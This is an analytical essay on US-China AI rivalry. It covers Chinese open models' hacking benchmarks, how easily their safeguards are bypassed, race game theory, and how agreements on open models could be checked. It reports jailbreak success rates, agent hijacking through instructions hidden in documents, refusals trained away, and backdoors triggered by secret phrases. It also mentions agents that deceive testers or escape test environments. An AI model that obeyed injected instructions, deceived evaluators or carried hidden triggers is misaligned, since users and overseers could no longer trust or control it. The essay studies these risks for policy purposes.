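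In Anthropic's main comparison, GLM-5.3 nearly matched the Mythos preview at writing exploits. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and the Mythos preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells controlled access to its own models, so it benefits if governments worry about open ones. But admitting that a rival had nearly matched Mythos was not good advertising for Anthropic.

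Broader measures are less clear. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 roughly level with April's models, including Mythos. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months puts it level with those of January or February, before Mythos. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. These results show that GLM-5.3 was well behind the autumn frontier, but not whether it had reached April's.

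In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company reports that the model scored 74.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* ("Moonshot opens the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which tops the Agent Arena ranking of open models"). These scores include credit for partial progress towards an exploit. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% in July's joint test. Moonshot tested its own model and may have run the test differently, but an open model now seems to be close to the level that the leading closed models had reached in July.

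The four-to-seven-month estimate predicted the arrival of Mythos-level exploit writing fairly well. The evidence is mixed for long attacks that require a model to plan and recover from mistakes. The best closed models have also improved since then. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's table, so defenders with access to these models still have an advantage.

Few people can run these open models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, which ITHome notes rules out ordinary graphics cards. But attackers can rent computers, and smaller models are improving. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published a 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT License. Compressed to the same degree, it would take up about 160 gigabytes. In Anthropic's test, it combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20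 minutes of a person's attention.

### How well the safeguards work

Capability tests don't show which model would be most useful to a criminal. The British and American institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards before testing them, to measure the most they could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An open model that is several months behind but helps with everything may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a better closed model that refuses to help.

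The evidence suggests that Chinese models have weak safeguards. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 models using widely known methods of bypassing safeguards. The models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The American group included gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, so the result isn't simply a comparison of open models with closed ones.

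CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American models. Hijacking harms the person using the agent, so it is a risk for Chinese companies and government offices as well as American ones. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the results may not apply to V4.

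AISI's more recent test of V4-Pro found that its occasional refusals did little to hinder the work. Kimi K3 did not refuse to attempt exploits or attacks. Zhipu said it had added filters, monitoring and refusal training to GLM-5.3 that could tell an attack from legitimate security work. Fasano and colleagues got past these protections with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time, and reported that the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Irregular, which doesn't sell a competing model but benefits from concern about AI security, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

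Chinese institutions also test for such problems, as Loke and Casper's example of the 15 open coding models shows. The think tank that ran that test has government ties, which may give it reasons to be lenient with domestic companies, but its work makes it harder to dismiss the whole subject as an American invention.

A developer can also try to make a model less capable of doing harm. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. This protection should last longer than a refusal, because removing a refusal doesn't give the model a skill it never learned. Somebody would have to teach the model that skill, which takes data and expertise.

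But in this case the effect was small. The published model solves 81% of the problems in Moonshot's own hacking test, and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* ("Moonshot AI publishes the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro"). GLM-5.3 solves only 57.1% in Moonshot's table, even though Zhipu trained it for this kind of work. A model that is very good at programming in general seems to pick up much of what it needs for hacking. If so, removing data can make a new model less dangerous, but not less dangerous than last summer's.

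### Evidence of misuse

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Test results show only what a model can do in a laboratory, so they can't establish that such attacks have happened.

Evidence of criminal interest is easier to find. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions are a good reason to expect attacks, but they don't show that one has happened. Bessent may have had intelligence he couldn't share. To persuade a Chinese delegation, though, American officials would need to describe at least one case and explain how they knew which model the attackers had used.

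Misuse of open models is hard to observe from outside. When criminals use Claude, Anthropic can see their requests, and it has published reports on hackers and an espionage campaign that used its models. Nobody receives such records from a privately run copy of an open model such as GLM-5.2. A lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe, and the published cases involving closed models don't show that closed models are more dangerous. The most dramatic incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved closed American models that their developer was supposed to be controlling. Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception or rule-breaking by agents using Chinese models, but no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control.

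The greatest change may come in ordinary crime. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals have to break in, stay hidden, move through the victim's network and collect the money, and that they don't usually fail because of one difficult task. A private AI agent could help with several of these jobs at once. Low prices make this more plausible. A long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. V4-Pro is less capable, but criminals looking for any poorly protected company can afford many failed attempts.

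There is even less evidence for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AI models now do better than experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. It estimates that open models are generally four to eight months behind closed ones, so they should soon have similar knowledge if they don't already. On BioMysteryBench, a biology test in Moonshot's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, and the three American models scored between 78.9% and 81.9%.

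However, a good score on biology questions doesn't mean a beginner could make a dangerous virus, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI says its estimate for cyber shouldn't be applied to other fields. A head start is also worth less in biology, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, which a company can send to millions of computers in a day. Until there is better evidence, the case for caution about open models and biology rests more on how bad the outcome could be than on any demonstrated increase in risk.

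### Could holding models back make people less safe?

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's policy on Mythos. Zhipu argued that powerful defensive tools should be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, not only to organisations that a few companies choose.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best example in Zhipu's favour. The Chinese open model that helped contain OpenAI's agents was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The case shows that an open model can be useful in a real emergency, but it doesn't show that a closed model would have failed.

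A second argument is that restricted models can become unavailable when people need them, as Fable did in June. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes the opening the shutdown created for Chinese suppliers. If users moved to a model with weaker safeguards, the restriction may have made them less safe, but the article is about the companies' prospects and doesn't measure security.

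What some defenders achieved with early access counts against these arguments. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it received Mythos, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also gives some of the credit to big improvements in how the company's engineers used such models. Anthropic says that participants in its early-access programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those flaws may not all have been repaired, but the participants had at least four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

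The same repairs can help attackers. Open-source projects such as Firefox publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update, and the fix shows where the flaw was. In April, Chmura predicted that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase (*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). In the autumn, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could carry out such attacks (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

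Using only public information, the model built web pages that stole a file from anyone who visited them with any of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing, and similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000. For comparison, Anthropic reports that Mythos built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, though it was attempting a different kind of attack.

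Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They recommend that software makers release fixes faster and keep them private until release, which would help whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. Large, well-funded projects can follow this advice more easily than others. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of Delangue's view, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

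The evidence therefore supports delaying the release of some models more than it supports keeping them closed permanently. After a model has been withheld for several months, the best-prepared defenders have fixed many of the flaws in their software, attackers can probably get a similar model elsewhere, and smaller teams still have no access. Zhipu accepted part of this reasoning when it gave selected security companies GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. At Mozilla's pace in April, two weeks would be enough for about 200 fixes. That would be useful for one browser, but two weeks is too short for the many organisations that need months to install an update.

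The right length of the delay may differ between the two countries. An American company's list of trusted defenders is unlikely to include a Chinese power grid or hospital, so the first model of this kind that Chinese defenders can use freely may be a Chinese open one. Chinese defenders would then have some reason to want a shorter delay than Americans do. The two countries still run a lot of the same software, so when Mozilla repairs a flaw, users in both are protected. Software used only in China, which no American company has checked, would benefit less from a delay in the United States than from one in which Chinese developers shared their models with Chinese defenders first.

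## Does treating AI as a zero-sum race prevent cooperation?

Fixing a flaw in Firefox protects users in both the United States and China, so the two countries share some interests in AI. But many officials and company leaders describe AI as a race that one country will win and the other lose. Shao and Graylin hope to ease this rivalry by treating civilian AI as a common resource, and Chinese state media call for AI development that is "not zero-sum".

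People in this debate often conflate two claims. The first is that the contest is zero-sum, so neither country can gain except at the other's expense. The second is that calling it zero-sum makes it so, because each government then expects the other to race and races too. The first claim depends on what the two countries stand to gain and lose, while the second depends on how leaders form their expectations. Someone could be sure that both countries would gain from restraint and still doubt that less competitive language would bring it about.

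### A game with a shared danger

A hypothetical game shows how the two claims differ. Each government either races to build the most powerful AI or holds back to make its models safer. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race or both hold back, neither gets ahead. But racing may cause a catastrophe in which each side loses C. The chance of a catastrophe is 8% if one country races, 10% if both do, and zero if neither does.

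If C is 100, a lone racer gains 10 but faces an expected loss of 8 (8% of 100), for a net gain of 2. Its rival loses 10 and faces the same expected loss of 8, for a total of −18. If both race, each expects to lose 10.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each side (C) | Neither races | Only one races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 each | Racer +10, other −10 | 0 each | Race |
| 100 | 0 each | Racer +2, other −18 | −10 each | Race |
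| 200 | 0 each | Racer −6, other −26 | −20 each | Do what the other does |
| 600 | 0 each | Racer −38, other −58 | −60 each | Hold back |

If there is no danger of catastrophe, the game is zero-sum. Each country's gain equals the other's loss, so no agreement could leave both better off, and each does best by racing.

At C = 100 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the neighbours who wanted a street light. Both countries would be better off at 0 than at −10, so the contest is no longer zero-sum. But each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so persuading the two governments that they have common interests would not remove the temptation to race.

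At C = 200, a country that races alone now expects to lose 6, so it would rather hold back if the other does. If the other races, it would still race, because it expects to lose 20 by racing and 26 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Both countries could settle into restraint or racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Here, a government does better on average by holding back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If it puts the chance at 60%, it expects to lose 10.4 by holding back and 11.6 by racing. At 40%, it expects to lose 15.6 by holding back and 14.4 by racing.

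Talk of a race could therefore do the most damage when the shared danger is serious but not overwhelming, which in this game means a C between 125 and 500. Below that range, a government would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and above it, a government would do better not to race even if its rival did.

Talking about winning and losing can also make people overlook the danger. A leader who thinks only about who gets ahead will think the country is in the top row of the table even if it is really in the third. A government that does see the danger may still race if it believes its rival doesn't. Nobody knows the values of C or of the probabilities, so there is a lot of room to persuade leaders either way.

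### Models of a technology race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

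Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what they call enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, less enmity always makes a disaster less likely, but information can, surprisingly, make it more likely. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. "Skill matters a lot" means that skill can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and "skill matters little" means that it can differ by up to half that gain.

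| Situation | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, skill matters a lot | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, skill matters a lot | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, skill matters little | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing both teams' skill can be more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, because it can reveal that the race is close. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and both teams know that the leader's skill is only 0.3 higher than its rival's. The leader then cuts its safety level to 0.3 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams didn't know how close they were, the leader would have less reason to cut safety so deeply. In the bottom row, where teams are less hostile and skill matters little, knowing both teams' skill is safer.

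Telling each other less about their AI capabilities would not necessarily make the United States and China safer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the more capable team always wins and that each team makes a single choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so the weaker state sometimes wins. In their model, two states that compare capabilities may find that they are nearly level and take fewer safety precautions, or that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is usually stronger. Openness is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capabilities mainly when a small lead makes victory almost certain.

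Mutual restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated, each side can see what the other is doing, and no single round gives the cheat a permanent victory. If the C = 100 game is repeated every year, a government that breaks a mutual pause gains 2 a year until its rival notices and starts racing, after which both lose 10 a year. Cheating is a bad choice if the rival notices after one year, but more attractive if it stays secret for six, because the cheat has gained 12 by then.

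*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. As in the invented game, both firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, and either can happen in between. Hiding capabilities until a product comes out makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The paper is about profit-seeking companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

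In their version of pacing, the leading firm stops at a chosen point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the trailing firm keeps going at full speed. The leader may lose its lead, an outcome American officials say they will not accept.

People seem to behave roughly as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave similarly, a policy of keeping China behind may make Chinese developers less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap made a disaster more likely between bitter rivals but less likely between milder ones.

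### Experiments with the name of a game

The best evidence that labels matter comes from laboratory experiments. In 2004 the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Some were told it was the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game", but the rules and payments were the same. According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate when it was called the Community Game.

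*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports the difference as 34.6 percentage points, among 48 people who each played seven rounds with the same partner. The psychologists ran a second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to American students. People who tried to predict how others would play greatly underestimated the effect of the label.

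Later experiments found smaller effects or none. The 2023 paper collects them and adds one of its own.

| Experiment | People | Names compared | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues, 2004 | 48 | Community, Wall Street | +34.6 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012 | 448 | Community, Stock Market | +18.5 points |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, 2015 | 52 | Community, Banker | −8.9 points |
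| Columbus and colleagues, 2020 | 204 | Community, Stock Exchange | +10.7 points |

In the new experiment, 188 people in Zurich played in groups of four. Each person received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally, so each point contributed returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Calling the game the Community Game or the Wall Street Game made no clear difference to contributions in a single round, but over ten rounds people gave more under the Community name. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite result from a game with leaders and followers, where people gave more under the Wall Street name.

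Labels appear to work by changing what people expect of each other. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) found that the label's effect disappeared when only one player had a choice, or when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" had made people kinder, it should have done so in those cases too. *Do people care about social context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) found that the name of the game had no effect in three large experiments where one person decided how to divide some money and the other had no say. Even the reversed result in the leadership experiment vanished once the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs.

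This fits the invented game. A purely selfish player would never cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, whatever its name. But many people are willing to cooperate if they think the other person will, and for them the choice is more like the one at C = 200. The game's name can sway their choice because they know almost nothing else about their partner.

Governments know a great deal about each other from spying, decades of history and a record of which promises the other side kept. In the laboratory, both players also hear the same name for the game from a neutral experimenter, whereas the US and Chinese governments each choose their own name and suspect the other's. Players can bring their own interpretation to a game. When researchers introduced a common-pot game to the Orma people of Kenya, the players recognised it as *harambee*, a local custom of contributing to shared projects. Chinese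 officials who have lived through years of chip controls may likewise see an American proposal for a joint slowdown as containment, whatever the proposal is called.

Another reason to expect little from better wording is that the experiments found clear effects only when they compared a friendly name with a hostile one. Those that compared either with a neutral name found no significant difference. Simply dropping the word "race" might therefore achieve little unless something more encouraging replaced it.

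### Does race talk start races?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat race rhetoric as a danger distinct from the race itself. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners, but talk of a race can do harm even before there is one, if it persuades people that there is no time for caution. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI leadership.

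Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, makes the stronger claim that race talk is self-fulfilling. American companies, she argues, describe Chinese AI as an existential threat because this wins bipartisan support in Washington. Chinese leaders hear this too, and if they believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, they have a strong reason to speed up, which then seems to confirm the American warnings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology firms promoting this story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

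The companies' motives are plausible, since talk of a race helps them argue for subsidies and against regulation, but it is harder to show that their words changed Chinese policy. Werner points to China's limits on exporting gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and to its $47.5 billion chip fund, announced in May 2024. Both are at least as easy to explain as responses to American chip controls, which would have done the same harm whatever language Washington used to announce them. The fund was also China's third such investment in a decade, so the policy is older than the current rhetoric.

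A mistaken belief in a race can push one side to race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. But the mistake was about German progress, made in wartime and under secrecy, and better intelligence would have corrected it more reliably than describing the rivalry in different terms.

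Talk of a race does not always rule out agreement. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott criticises the Trump administration for titling its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the AI Race", and compares this with the Cold War space race. Scott also notes that the space race led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The two superpowers agreed on rules for space while each was still trying to reach the Moon first.

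### The realist reply

Realist scholars of international relations would say that focusing on how people describe AI competition overlooks its cause. No world government protects a state from its rivals, so each state has to consider whether its rivals would gain more from cooperation, as well as whether it would gain at all. A deal that makes two countries richer could still endanger one of them if the other gains more and spends the money on weapons. These relative gains matter most between military rivals. Vladimir Putin, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues quote, said that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government that took him literally would compete for that lead whether or not anyone called it a race.

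The invented game shows how strong this reply is. If a government cares only about the difference between its own result and its rival's, a catastrophe doesn't affect its calculation, because it hits both equally. Racing alone always puts the government 20 points ahead. For such a government, the contest is zero-sum however large C becomes.

Even a weak zero-sum attitude can prevent cooperation. Suppose that at C = 200 a government counts each point its rival loses as a quarter of a point gained. If it races alone, it loses 6 points but values its rival's loss of 26 at 6.5, so it comes out half a point ahead. It would then race even if it were certain that the other side would hold back, which turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

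But 16 of the 26 points come from the catastrophe. It would be strange for a government to count a pandemic in its rival's cities as a success while its own cities suffered the same one. The other 10 points already account for the shift in power that realists worry about. Their argument is convincing for technology that could decide a war, but much less so for accidents that would harm both countries without strengthening either.

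Cooperation on safety can shift power even when the research doesn't improve performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint research might reveal secrets. For example, researchers estimating how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's power grid might need to know the grid's weaknesses in detail. This is a reason to choose the subjects of cooperation carefully. A country that warns its rival that one of its own AI agents has escaped gives the rival far less to exploit.

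### How much is there to win?

Realists usually assume that the winner of the AI race will gain a very large prize. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, questions this in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He accepts that the United States and China are competing, but not that they are running towards a single finish line. They compete to develop the most advanced models, to build computing power, to get other countries to adopt their technology and standards, and to put AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others.

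When Kahl wrote in January, American firms controlled about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese firms about 10%. The best American models were still ahead, but only marginally for everyday jobs such as summarising documents. He thought each country would most likely lead in different areas, which he called an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity, and that Washington should therefore prepare for a long competition and talk to Beijing about the risks they share.

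If Kahl is right, a lone racer gains less than the realists think. If the prize in the invented game falls from 10 to 5 and C stays at 100, a country that races alone expects to lose 3 instead of gaining 2. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, although the danger is no greater than before. Leaders who understood this would have a reason to hold back if they expected their rival to understand it too, even if they didn't trust its intentions.

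The weak point in Kahl's argument is that a lead in one area might spread to the others. If AI systems take over much of the work of designing better AI, a country a few months ahead could extend its lead each month, and then use its models to improve its chips, factories and weapons. The race might then have something like a finish line after all. His argument fits the competition for customers well, but it is less reassuring about the most advanced models, where the dangers are also greatest.

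*The IAEA Solution* suggests how rivals could sometimes use their different strengths to strike a bargain. In its model, the trailing country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Each side keeps the bargain because it is better off than in a race. With AI, though, the leader would have to find something valuable to share that didn't also help its rival catch up.

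### Amodei's essay and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed giving independent evaluators continuing access to the laboratories during model training. He also wrote that pacing would eventually have to be global and would need cooperation with China.

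In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep China behind by continuing to block sales of the best chips, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of model weights. According to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September that spreading fear, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and Global Times called the proposals a Cold War manual for the AI industry.

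The ministry's statement appears to support the view that framing AI as a zero-sum race prevents cooperation. The ministry objected to the tone and the talk of a Chinese threat, but did not reject the idea of slowing down. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to the framing, not taking a position on how pacing might work.

But he added that Beijing would consider how a safety proposal affected the balance between the two countries as well as how it affected safety. Amodei was asking China to accept a slowdown that would preserve an American lead, along with measures to increase that lead. Warmer language would not have changed those terms. They are also quite different from pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the trailing party is free to catch up.

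Supporters of pairing chip controls with safety talks usually argue that a lead makes caution easier, but this is true only for the leading country. The country behind sees a rival asking for restraint while keeping its advantage, and has little reason to expect the restraint to last once the lead is secure.

玉渊谭天, the state broadcaster's social-media account, made a similar argument before Xi's visit to Washington, writing that serious discussions could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were just as effective for its own AI companies. A player in an assurance game makes this kind of demand when it doubts the other side. Each player would prefer that both hold back, but wants to see the other do it first. Amodei himself told CBS that a joint speed limit on AI was a long-term aim and would probably be very difficult to achieve.

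### Talks between rivals

The two governments agreed to talk despite the harsh words, so zero-sum language does not make cooperation impossible. Within a week of the Foreign Ministry's statement, Bessent and He Lifeng had agreed to set up the dialogue. By then the Trump administration had been promising to win the AI race for more than a year and had threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions.

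The two presidents' statements were a poor guide to their governments' actions. Trump ruled out sharing American advances but agreed to the talks and the incident channel. Xi urged other countries to embrace open source while his officials were preparing export controls on powerful models.

New evidence of danger emerged in 2026, above all Claude Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Zhao, Chinese guidance on AI safety now covers models that deceive their testers, escape from test environments or improve themselves. In the terms of the invented game, both governments seem to have raised their estimate of C. They did so while still using the language of competition, which suggests that leaders care more about the danger they see than about what they call the contest.

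The talks are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that zero-sum thinking limits how far cooperation can go. An emergency line puts neither country at a disadvantage in the race, so even determined rivals should want one. Neither government has agreed to slow down, withhold a model or give up an advantage. Race thinking could explain this, but so could a real rivalry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that both governments had an interest in guardrails for human control of AI, and that neither would abandon its pursuit of a technological advantage.

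A commitment that required one of them to give something up would be a better test. If the United States delayed a powerful model and China then delayed one too, for example, the obstacle would look more like mistrust than incompatible interests. But each would have to know that the other was holding back and had not just stopped announcing its progress. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities applies here because governments can see when an open model is released but not what a laboratory has trained and kept private.

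## Can an agreement on open models be checked without giving technology away?

An agreement to hold back dangerous models would be of little use if neither country could tell whether the other was keeping it. Loke and Casper think open models are the best place to start, because researchers anywhere can download the weights and check them against a standard. They write in The Wire China that closed models would require "blind trust or specialized infrastructure". They are right about models that a developer has already published, but much of what an agreement would need to cover happens before publication or after the download.

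### A joint test of a published model

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a new model, and one American and one Chinese government laboratory agree to test it together.

1. Both laboratories download the weights and run the files through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, so if the two strings match, both laboratories have the same model.
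2. They agree on 100 hacking tasks, the software that will run the model, the tools it may use and what counts as success.
3. Each laboratory runs the tests on its own computers.
4. They compare scores and rerun the tests if they differ.

The American laboratory reports that the model completed 41 tasks, and the Chinese laboratory reports 10. Their records show that they forgot to agree on the number of attempts, and the American laboratory allowed five per task while the Chinese laboratory allowed one. If the model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so both laboratories were right. When the Chinese laboratory reruns the tests with five attempts, the model completes 43 tasks. The remaining gap of two tasks is small enough to be chance, because a model's answers vary between runs.

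If a large gap had remained, a laboratory in a third country could have downloaded the same files and repeated the work. Nobody has to take either government's word, and the developer reveals nothing it hadn't already published. With a closed model, outsiders can't be sure that the model answering their requests today is the one they tested last week.

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests Chinese open models without China's help. The advantage of a joint test is that both sides accept the result. Chinese officials have little reason to accept CAISI's findings if they took no part in the test.

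A joint test can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the American team gets the model to write a working attack, it can show the Chinese team how, and the Chinese team can repeat it. If neither team succeeds, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when given a secret phrase, which the testers would have no reason to type.

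### What the weights don't show

How much the weights can prove depends on what the two countries have promised.

| What an agreement might require | What published weights show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published models must refuse certain requests | Whether the model refuses them in tests | Whether users have since removed the refusals |
| Developers must not publish models above a set size | The number of parameters | What developers have built and kept private |
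| Developers must report very large training runs | Very little | How much data and computing power the developer used |
| Governments must assess powerful models before release | Nothing | Whether any official looked, or would have refused |

It is hard to reconstruct how a model was trained from its weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, and 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train on 200 trillion. Only the larger run would exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ in China's draft export rules, but the weight files would be the same size.

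Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues describe possible remedies in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Researchers are developing ways to confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, and to measure how much specialised hardware someone has used. But a developer would have to cooperate with such checks, and the methods for measuring hardware use are at an early stage.

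The hash can't be used to trace modified copies, because changing one weight changes the whole string. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggests research on whether developers could build "kill switches" into models, or digital fingerprints that would reveal which model a hostile group had used. Fingerprints would help the people running the incident channel, but someone able to train away a model's refusals might also be able to remove a fingerprint.

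Governments also can't tell from a model's weights whether another government would have stopped its release. Because China's draft includes automatic licences, Washington wouldn't know whether any official had examined a powerful Chinese model before it appeared. If no such models appeared for six months, Washington couldn't tell whether the ministry was refusing licences or the developers had nothing ready. Beijing would have the same difficulty with American laboratories, which already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons.

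The weights have no bearing on promises about how a model is used. For example, the Shenzhen commitment on military AI that AsiaOne reported depends on what officers do with the model.

### Testing before release

A joint test that starts on publication day and takes two weeks will end long after people around the world have copied the model, so the laboratories could only warn defenders of any danger they found. A developer that expects checks after release has a reason to be careful with its next model, but such checks offer little protection if the first careless release causes a disaster.

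Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange of testing methods that he expects doesn't require either country to show the other a model. Confirming that the other country has used the methods requires more, and each way of doing so has its own price:

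- A government could test its own developers' models and share a summary. It would reveal little, but the other side would have to trust the summary.
- Foreign testers could send requests to the unreleased model. The developer would reveal what the model can do, and its answers could help a rival train another one. The testers would reveal which dangers worry them and how they look for them.
- The developer could hand over the weights. The testers could then repeat every test, but they would also have the model.
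- Inspectors could visit the laboratory. They might learn about its hardware and security as well as the model.

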